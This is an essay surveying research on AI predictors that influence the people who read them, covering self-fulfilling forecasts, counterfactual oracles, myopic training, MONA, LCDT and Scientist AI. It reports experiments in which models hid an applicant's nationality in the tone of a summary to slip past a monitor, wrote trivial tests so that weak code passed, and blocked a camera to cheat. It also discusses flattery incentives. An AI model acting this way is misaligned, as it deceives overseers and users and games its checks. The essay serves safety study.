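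People can also lead a predictor to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Abram Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about an all-purpose forecasting machine, and discussed it in the comments on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Demski describes someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to follow its answers. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers strengthen it. This feedback produces self-fulfilling forecasts even though neither the person nor the learning algorithm is searching for them. Demski adds that if the machine could anticipate this process, it might forecast the end result immediately.

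Maxwell had argued that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would represent itself as just another object in the world and have no information about what it was about to predict. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. It would then have the information about its own predictions that Maxwell thought it would lack.

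The dispute may matter less than it seems. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell points out that operators could reach a self-fulfilling forecast just by repeating a question. Each time, the machine accounts for how people will respond to its previous answer, until its answer stops changing. Two machines that know nothing about themselves could do the same by reacting to each other's forecasts.

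### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training methods lead a system to change its own future data. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a system would not learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its performance. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

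In one test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

In the other test, a system plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should always have defected.

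Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues also added population-based training, which trains many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Systems trained this way, however, often accepted a loss now for a gain later, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

One reason is that the replacement step can measure performance after several rounds, when earlier sacrifices have increased the reward. But the problem also appeared when replacement happened after every round. A system that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Selection can therefore favour cooperation even if it is based only on the current reward.

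Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the second test without any population. Although it was set to ignore future rewards, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It learns the average reward for each action, but its own past actions affect those averages. Cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and loses half a point, so its estimates for the two actions can be about equal.

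Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles users will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

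At low accuracy, the population-based systems caused less change than the ordinary ones, and they caused more only above 60% accuracy. This is some evidence that a system can have an incentive to steer users but not act on it until it predicts fairly well. But the researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, and the predictor was a very small network.

The experiments are most relevant to companies that compare several versions of a system on live users and keep the best. If a company scores each version on users that version has had time to influence, the comparison can have the same effect as population-based training. Harmless training of the individual versions may then make little difference.

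The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each system to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any change it makes benefits another system. This nearly eliminated the problem in both simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Must a good predictor seek control?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even a system trained to imitate people could become dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* as follows. Excellent prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about, so some part of the system must make them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, and that part of the system will notice this and try to take control.

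Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which taking over the world is much less obviously useful. Their main objection, however, is that learning should favour a simple model in which the decision-making part's choices affect only the current calculation, over a more complex one in which they also affect the world outside the computer. Both models fit the training experience equally well, because those choices never had a visible effect outside the computer before the calculation ended. A system with the simpler model has no incentive to influence the outside world.

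Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner needs a more complex model than a predictor does, even if a good predictor of people already needs a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer it runs on. A description of the world includes only the choices the system does make. A planner must also consider choices it will not make, and this requires extra information about how they would affect the world.

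They also reject the argument that a predictor is dangerous because it can simulate people making plans. To predict how someone would go about manufacturing computers, a system might work out which emails that person would send, but it can do that without sending them.

This reply is strong for systems trained on records of past behaviour, which are its subject. It covers influence during a calculation but not the effects of an answer that people read, and in the bank example those effects determine the loss. Cohen and Hutter were also trying to rule out human extinction, not manipulation. A perfect imitation of a dishonest salesman would probably not cause human extinction, but it would mislead customers.

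### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the reward for influencing readers. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the operators of their counterfactual oracle hide its answer from everyone, wait for the real outcome, and have an automatic system score the answer. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero, and people read the answer after it has shut down. Its reward is

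R = I × S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the real outcome, S is a measure of accuracy, and I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing from influencing people, because it earns no reward when they can read what it wrote. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

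One drawback is that the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If its operators hide 1% of them, they must ask a hundred questions on average for each one it learns from. They also have to do without the hidden answers, and they can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict how people will react to the second. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone still tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

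The answers are also wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 when investors saw a forecast of 6. For that company, only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts hidden from investors.

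A counterfactual oracle can still cause harm by accident. If rumours have already raised the bank's chance of failure to 60%, the oracle will correctly forecast 60% for a world in which nobody reads its answer. When the newspaper prints the forecast, depositors panic and the chance of failure rises to 99%, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause the panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's alternative, the low-bandwidth oracle, may choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This restriction makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Many people would include "The bank will fail" on such a list, for example. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking this kind of oracle about outcomes that its answer could make likely.

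### Changing how forecasts earn their score

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes forecasts don't affect outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that when forecasts do affect outcomes, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. For questions with two outcomes, Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in a model with audits.

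Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that the problem is very general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches what will actually happen, unless it is completely certain of some outcome. With the quadratic score and two outcomes, its error is at most

k × (distance of the forecast from 50%),

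where k is how far the outcome's probability can move for each point of change in the forecast. The optimal coin forecast reaches this limit. It is 33.3 points above 50%, and k is 0.2, which gives the error of 6.7 points. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For questions with two outcomes, a special scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. But the rule must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy matters less. It also still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. This remedy would therefore not be available in the opening case, where the reviewer can approve a draft,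 reject it or ask for changes.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, as ordinary gradient descent does. These methods lead to accurate forecasts without selecting the most predictable outcome. Their example is a bank for which forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each prove accurate. A forecast of about 97% gets the best expected log score, but the chance of a run is then 94%. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Either forecast is accurate, but the bank's chance of survival depends on where training started.

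*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. Two or more predictors forecast what would happen under each action open to a decision maker, who then takes the action with the best forecast result. Each predictor earns points only for being more accurate than the others. If two equally good predictors both correctly predict a panic, each has a log loss of 0.056, and if both correctly predict calm, each has a log loss of 0.325. The difference between their losses is zero either way, so neither gains from causing a panic. This would change if one were better at predicting panics.

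The paper proves that predictors competing in this way have no incentive to influence which action the decision maker takes, and that only this kind of competition makes honest forecasts possible. In a toy experiment, competing models did not learn to steer even when the environment rewarded it. Competition also stopped a model that had already learned to steer from doing so, faster and more completely than removing the reward for steering did.

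None of these remedies makes a predictor less useful to someone who wants to steer people. A counterfactual oracle with no incentive to influence the reviewer could still forecast the reviewer's verdict on each of 1,000 drafts. Its owner could then submit the draft it rated most likely to be approved.

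## Does short-sighted training remove the incentive to manipulate?

Making people easier to please takes time, so an AI has an incentive to do it only if it counts future scores. Suppose an AI adviser talks to the same user this month and next, and its score each month is the user's approval. Flattery scores 0.4 this month, because the user wanted help, and 1.0 next month, because the user has come to enjoy the praise. Plain advice scores 0.6 and then 0.5. An adviser that adds up both months will flatter, because flattery totals 1.4 and plain advice totals 1.1. A myopic adviser counts only this month's score, so it gives plain advice.

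Many training methods fall in between and multiply later scores by a discount factor γ. Flattery then wins if

0.4 + 1.0γ > 0.6 + 0.5γ,

which means γ above 0.4. An adviser with γ = 0.3 gives plain advice to a user who returns once. If the user returns every month indefinitely, with the same later scores each time, flattery wins whenever γ is above 0.29, so the same adviser flatters. Only γ = 0 rules out the long game whatever the later scores are. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger coauthored, calls such an agent "time-limited myopic". If its task is to imitate someone, for example, it will never imitate badly now to make the person easier to imitate later.

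Myopic training does not remove the incentive to persuade within a single output. Suppose the adviser writes one report, which would score 0.9 if misleading and 0.7 if plain. Myopia only makes the adviser ignore later scores, and there are none here, so it still writes the misleading report.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted systems

Training is myopic if the reward for each output depends only on that step. A system is myopic if it ignores the later effects of its outputs. Developers can choose myopic training, but they can't be sure it will produce a myopic system.

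Short-sighted training may not remove the incentive to manipulate, and one reason is that the learning algorithm may not do what its settings suggest. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learners to ignore future rewards, but the Q-learners often kept giving up immediate reward for a later gain.

Different motives can also produce the same output. An adviser with a plan to sell the user something next year might give plain advice now to win the user's trust. It earns the same 0.6 as an adviser with no plans, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. Myopic training gives a system no reason to acquire such a plan, but the system might bring one from earlier training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue schemes that its reward never encouraged.

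The immediate reward can also include a forecast. If an overseer scores each piece of advice by the total approval they expect it to earn, flattery gets a reward of 1.4 immediately. Training is still myopic, but the adviser learns to flatter, and it may have to think about next month to work out what the overseer will reward. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour to gain power, accordingly counts short training episodes that aim to produce long-term planning among the factors that make long-term goals more likely.

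### Letting the overseer look ahead

Developers usually want an AI to do things that pay off later, such as writing tests before writing a program. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves the long-term thinking to the overseer. In a situation s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the flattery example, an overseer who doesn't want the user to become dependent on praise might add 0 for flattery and 0.3 for plain advice, which then wins by 0.9 to 0.4.

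Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove how MONA changes a system's incentives. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from an action through later states of the world to later rewards, so the system has an incentive to control those states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the objective for the present action, so the system has no incentive to set them up. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for instance by making a human rater think its action will turn out well. The researchers say that MONA can't stop a chatbot from choosing a single reply that flatters the user.

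They tested it in three artificial settings where cheating takes at least two steps. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality.

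After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made better decisions than it could have without knowing nationality, though it hardly ever triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant who earned slightly more than she spent, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". With MONA and the same rewards, the model did about as well as it could without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

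The model trained in the ordinary way worded a text to influence a later reader and hid that influence from a monitor. The reader was the same model rather than a person, but an AI could learn to word messages for a human reader in the same way.

In another setting, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model came to write very simple tests and programs that passed them but failed the researchers' own tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. To give the model something to learn, the researchers had told it at the start to act as a bad programmer, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary training would cause this behavior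 in practice.

The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The task was to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the game. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward for both, but programs trained with MONA did not. When the researchers later used MONA to train a program that already cheated, the program stopped cheating.

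### When approval depends on results

Checking what each action would lead to may improve the overseer's estimates, but it can also restore the incentive to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model that made the loan decision, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

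The frozen model in effect predicted how a later reader would respond, and training optimised the summaries against it. The same could happen with human overseers. If they finish each task themselves in a simulation and reward the AI according to the result, the AI earns more reward by nudging them towards a shortcut they don't recognise as one. A prediction market could also cause the problem. Traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality, expect a high score and bid accordingly, and the overseer would then reward the hint without understanding why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend only on whether an action seems good to the overseer, and never on what it actually causes.

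Worse foresight makes the system less useful. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with a learned approval signal in place of the ideal one. In small pilot runs with the best-calibrated learned overseer, the program was never observed cheating, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ideal approval. A program that usually fails at its task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of observed cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

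In theory, the loss in performance can be small. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. But the system will probably miss good strategies that no overseer can recognise. The Go program AlphaGo once played a brilliant move that baffled top players, and an overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they judged the risks still too limited to justify this loss.

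Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. In a chat, the natural choice is one message. Farquhar and colleagues want each step to be too small to do unacceptable damage by itself, which may be a severe restriction for a system far more capable than humans. If one message from such a system could persuade a reviewer of almost anything, developers using MONA would have to make each step shorter than a message, and overseers would have to judge fragments of an argument.

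### Deciding as if nobody could be influenced

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a rule that also covers persuasion within a single output. It modifies causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. Before an LCDT agent chooses, it takes its causal model of the world and cuts the last link in every path that runs from its choice to a decision by any other agent, including its own future self. (The L stands for "lonely".) It then fills the gap with an average over its own possible actions:

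P(response) = sum over all a of P(response | a) × P(a),

where P(a) is a fixed prior probability that it will choose action a.

Suppose the report would earn an approval of 0.9 if misleading and 0.7 if plain, and the prior is 50% for each version. The LCDT adviser then expects an approval of 0.8 whichever version it writes, so it expects no gain from misleading the reader. For the same reason, it expects flattering a user now to have no effect on the user's approval next month.

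The agent makes these cuts only when it chooses an action. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model of how people react to it. An LCDT agent could therefore predict the reviewer as well as any other system without being disposed to steer the reviewer, though other people could still use its model to do so.

The drawback is that the adviser has no reason to write plainly either. Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door. They intend a narrower use, in which the agent works out what a trusted person or group would answer and gives that answer. Its score then depends only on how well its answer matches theirs, and no human decision comes between its choice and its score.

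LCDT's proposers also don't expect the rule to give an agent good goals. In one of their test problems, an agent can misbehave under supervision for a small reward or wait until nobody is watching and gain four times as much. An ordinary agent has a reason to behave well while it is being watched. The LCDT agent ignores how its behaviour affects the overseer, so it misbehaves at once, and developers can see and correct the problem.

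One commenter on the proposal pointed out that an agent which can't change which of two buttons a person presses could get around the rule by rewiring the buttons. Shimi and Hubinger's side replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring, so developers could catch it in training.

The same commenter imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn somebody's kite. The agent must treat the owner's later actions as independent of its choice, so it would predict both that the kite is gone and that the owner may still be flying it. Hubinger accepted this incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a decision. But the agent would also ignore any harm that affects its goals only through other people's decisions, so it might do someone great damage for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger again relied on developers noticing this in training, which seems much less reassuring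 if the agent's first opportunity to do such damage comes after release.

The most serious difficulty is that the rule protects only people the model labels as agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism with no part labeled as an agent, the rule lets the AI deceive that person. A commenter suggested that a system might conclude that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" have useful results. Byrnes similarly suggested that a person might look like a pile of rocks to a good enough predictor. A more detailed model of people could therefore weaken the safeguard, unless developers find a reliable way to label people as agents.

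### Giving no credit for changed preferences

LCDT cuts every path through another person's decisions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut only the paths that run through something they call delicate, such as a user's preferences or political beliefs. A delicate thing is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. In the flattery example, advice affects next month's approval in two ways:

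```
advice ──────────────────────────────► approval
   │                                      ▲
   └────✕────► user's preferences ────────┘
```

The user may approve because the advice was useful, which is the upper path. The user may also approve because earlier flattery gave them a taste for praise, which is the lower path. Training removes the credit for the lower path by scoring an action a as

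expected reward if the system does a, but preferences develop as they would have under a default action.

Suppose flattery would earn only 0.5 next month if the user's taste for praise had not grown. Flattery is then worth 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while plain advice is still worth 1.1, assuming it leaves preferences alone. The adviser can therefore look months ahead without having an incentive to flatter.

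Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot sees that the path is clear and takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but doesn't plan to cause them.

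They also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster. They scored the competing recommenders as if users' interests had stayed as they were at the start, or had developed under random recommendations. This slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

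Removing the incentive didn't stop the simulated users' interests from changing. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifts them more because it keeps showing the same topics. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people already hear arguments from many directions, but they have no proof.

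Like LCDT, the method has trouble with a single misleading report. If the reader's beliefs count as delicate, the AI gets no credit for changing them, whether by deceiving the reader or by explaining something. If they don't count as delicate, the incentive to mislead remains. Developers would have to separate good changes of belief from bad ones, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation.

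To use the method, developers have to draw the causal diagram, decide what is delicate, and estimate how users' preferences would have developed under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide that estimate for effects over more than one step, so developers also need a simulation or further assumptions. The most principled version of the method therefore requires a good predictor of how users respond to interventions, which is also what someone would need to manipulate them.

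### Ngo's case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, who argued in 2020 that it makes training much harder and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit.

Short-sighted training is harder because the supervisor has to judge actions before seeing their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. AlphaGo's designers could reward it for winning. Ngo thinks building it would have taken them years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the advantages of each move. Similarly, a speech is easier to judge after seeing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

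Ngo also showed that myopic training can encourage the same long-term planning as ordinary training. If M(s, a) is any approval that a supervisor gives for action a in situation s, one can construct a reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in the next situation)

for which a far-sighted learner would choose the same actions. Take the overseer who scores flattery at 1.4 and plain advice at 1.1 because of the approval they will eventually earn. The best scores available next month are 1.0 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the formula gives rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, which are the original scores for this month. A myopic adviser trained on the overseer's forecasts and a far-sighted adviser trained on the user's actual approval both learn to flatter, and both benefit from thinking about next month.

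Ngo argues that the risk of manipulation depends on how well the supervisor can predict the AI. Suppose an AI gets a reward for each paragraph of a novel and plans a bestseller that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may influence the supervisor to give the first paragraph a higher reward. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to include the propaganda is probably also too vague to train an AI for demanding work. For example, a supervisor who wants an AI to build a rocket has to know which bolts it will need months later.

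Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that myopic training need not produce a system that thinks myopically. He defended such training because he thought small mistakes in approval were much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in a long-term reward. For example, an AI trained to win a boat race learned to go round in circles collecting points. Shah argued that a person asked to approve each action would not have approved the circling.

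Ngo replied with the example of an AI that collects berries. If the supervisor approves whatever will lead to more berries, the AI learns to gain power, since power helps it get berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the AI trying to take over the world. Ngo pointed out that an equally observant supervisor could penalise this in ordinary training too. So they disagree mainly about whether people can judge actions well without working out their consequences. Shah thinks people do this much of the time, by habit and rule of thumb, and he hopes other methods can keep the supervisor more capable than the AI. Ngo thinks that to train an AI to find new strategies, the supervisor will have to estimate outcomes.

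Hubinger objected that the argument about manipulation does not apply to an AI trained purely to imitate its overseer. The overseer writes their own answer, and training measures how much the AI's answer differs from it, so nobody predicts what the AI's answer will lead to. Ngo accepted this but doubted that such an AI could compete with others.

The MONA experiments came five years later and give each of them some support. With identical rewards, one-step training prevented cheating that ordinary training caused, which is the kind of benefit Ngo had not seen evidence for. But the cheating came back once the approval included an accurate forecast of what a later reader would do, much as one would expect from the argument about the novel. The benefit therefore looks real for work that an overseer can judge step by step on its merits, but doubtful for new alignment research, where an overseer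 may not know whether a step is useful until someone has tried it.

A truly myopic system may also answer questions about the distant future poorly. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) considers a model that optimizes only for measures people can check soon after it answers. If someone asks whether a safety rule will still be working in three years, such a model has an incentive to give an answer that looks good now. The paper proposes asking the model what it will predict at the next time step, rewarding it according to what it then predicts, and using the real outcome only for the final forecast. With monthly steps, this would turn a three-year question into 36 short ones. But if people act on the forecasts along the way, each forecast can affect the next one, and the model could again earn reward by influencing people.

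## Is a predictor safe if it is used as a tool and not as an agent?

Short-sighted training still rewards a system for its immediate effect on people. A more radical proposal is to build a system that only answers questions and whose answers are never selected for their effect on the reader. The company in the opening case could ask such a system how the reviewer would respond to a draft, and get a probability from a system that isn't rewarded for any particular verdict.

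### Google Maps and its critics

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early case for this in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal of getting the driver to go anywhere, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

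Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by what a program does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always build a tool instead of an agent, because most software already keeps the calculation separate from the step that follows it.

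His tool therefore contains a planner and lacks only the step that carries out the plan. If the company asks it for the draft with the best chance of approval, it will run the same search an agent would, then print the unsound draft with an accurate explanation of why the reviewer would misread it. The tool protects its user from deception much better than it protects the reviewer, because a dishonest user would submit the draft instead of throwing it away.

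In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky focused on the step that explains the plan. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions, so programmers would have to add a component that picks an explanation people can follow. Formally, that component would predict what each explanation would lead the user to believe and choose the one with the best result, which makes it a planner that influences the user's beliefs.

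Yudkowsky borrowed an example of how a predictor used as a tool could cause harm if programmers score it on the accuracy of the predictions it explains. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system reports that the user's death is near and unavoidable. The user despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If programmers instead scored the system only on how good the outcome was, it might give a false prediction because the user would bring about a good outcome by acting on it. Yudkowsky accepted that a system that only suggests plans might be the best design, but he denied that it was obviously safe.

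How far this applies depends on how the program chooses its explanations. Google Maps fills in a fixed template of turns and distances, so it doesn't have to search over drivers' reactions. A template probably won't be enough to explain an unfamiliar safety rule, so the programmers of an AI that does research would be under more pressure to let it search for explanations that work.

### Why tools tend to become agents

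The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with tools, even if tools are safer. One reason is that waiting for people slows a system down. If human decisions take up half of a trading system's time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. People can also become the least reliable part of the system. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, players at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as a misplaced click.

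Gwern's other reason is that agents should also become better at predicting, because they can choose which data to collect. For example, a trial that is adjusted as results come in can often yield more information from the same number of participants than one with a fixed plan. A system that is allowed to message people and observe what they do can collect the data it needs for interventional prediction, while a pure tool depends on someone else to run the experiment.

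Karnofsky anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that if teams racing for power choose to build agents, the right response is security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. This is reasonable, but it implies that the tool design does not itself prevent anyone from turning the tool into an agent.

### Getting useful work from a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and four colleagues looked for a way to use a powerful predictor without choosing actions directly by their predicted outcomes. Always taking the action predicted to make the most people happy might produce people who only look happy on camera. They propose instead to treat a language model as a predictor of documents. The user supplies the start of a document that capable people might have written, and the model predicts the rest.

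GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution existed. When the prompt presented the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model did try to present a solution. But the new heading only made the document more likely to *claim* to solve the problem, because users can condition on what a document looks like but not on whether it is correct.

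To stop the model from predicting a parody, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on detailed analysis from other sources and on signed testimonials from researchers who accept the solution. This should exclude jokes, but a testimonial is also a human response, so conditioning on it favours any text that would lead researchers to sign, for good or bad reasons. This is the Bayes construction again, and asking for "a proposal the reviewers accept" has the same effect. In the pool of drafts, conditioning on a few approvals helped, but conditioning on a hundred made the result almost certainly unsound.

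It is safer to condition the predictor on how a document was produced than on how readers received it. For example, the company could ask for the notes of an experienced team that spent two years trying to break the rule. This favours competent authors without directly favouring persuasive ones. It also keeps the real reviewer's verdict as an independent check, because nobody has used a prediction of that verdict to choose the draft.

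### When the likeliest author is a manipulative AI

Even a conditional that leaves out approval can lead to manipulation if it specifies something people are unlikely to achieve. A brilliant chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a program by 2022. Likewise, if a user asks for a complete solution to alignment dated next year, the author the predictor rates most likely may be an AI trying to manipulate whoever reads it.

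Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and could fake whatever the user specifies. If people had a 10% chance of producing the requested work, there is about a 1% chance that the predicted author is the AI. If people had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the figure is 91%. When the predicted author is the AI, the output is the predictor's best guess at what a manipulator would write, even though the predictor itself has no goal of manipulating anyone. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even an imperfect guess could be dangerous to read.

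They consider several ways to make a human author more likely:

- The user can describe a world in which AI progress has slowed, for instance because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. This makes future AI authors less likely, but doesn't rule out an AI that already exists and is faking the evidence.
- Developers can train the predictor only on older data, from a time when such an AI was less plausible. They would lose a lot of useful data.
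- The user can divide the work into many modest requests. But the user can't feed each answer into the next request, because a year of research that appears overnight again suggests an AI author.
- The user can ask only for work that people could plausibly have done.

The last option is the most dependable. Hubinger and colleagues think conditioning can't safely produce work that no conceivable human society could do. The work within that limit may still include a great deal of alignment research. But the limit has probably tightened since they wrote in 2023, because AI systems now produce much more text and do some kinds of work better than any person. They were also unsure whether chatbots trained on human approval still behave like predictors, so their advice may not apply to the models most people use.

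### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a purpose-built predictor called Scientist AI. A user submits a statement and receives the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the organisation now developing the design, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 is given a probability of 0.05. A system that returns only a number has far fewer ways to influence a reader than one that chooses its words. In theory, the data and the system's starting assumptions also determine a single correct number for each question, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect.

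Scientist AI also separates what people claim from what is true. Its training data record measurements as facts, but most other text only as something that someone wrote, so the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. It might give a probability of 0.99 to "The reviewer will approve this draft" and 0.05 to "This rule will work". The first probability would be more useful to a manipulator. The second is the independent measure of soundness that the company lacked when it trained its AI on approval, and if the company can trust it, it can see that the draft exploits the reviewer.

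In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the main safety argument. They require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it can reward a prediction for fitting a fixed set of data but never for what happens after someone reads it. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, since this could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. The predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing an answer if asked, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

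Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, with each predictor weighted by how likely it was before training began. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

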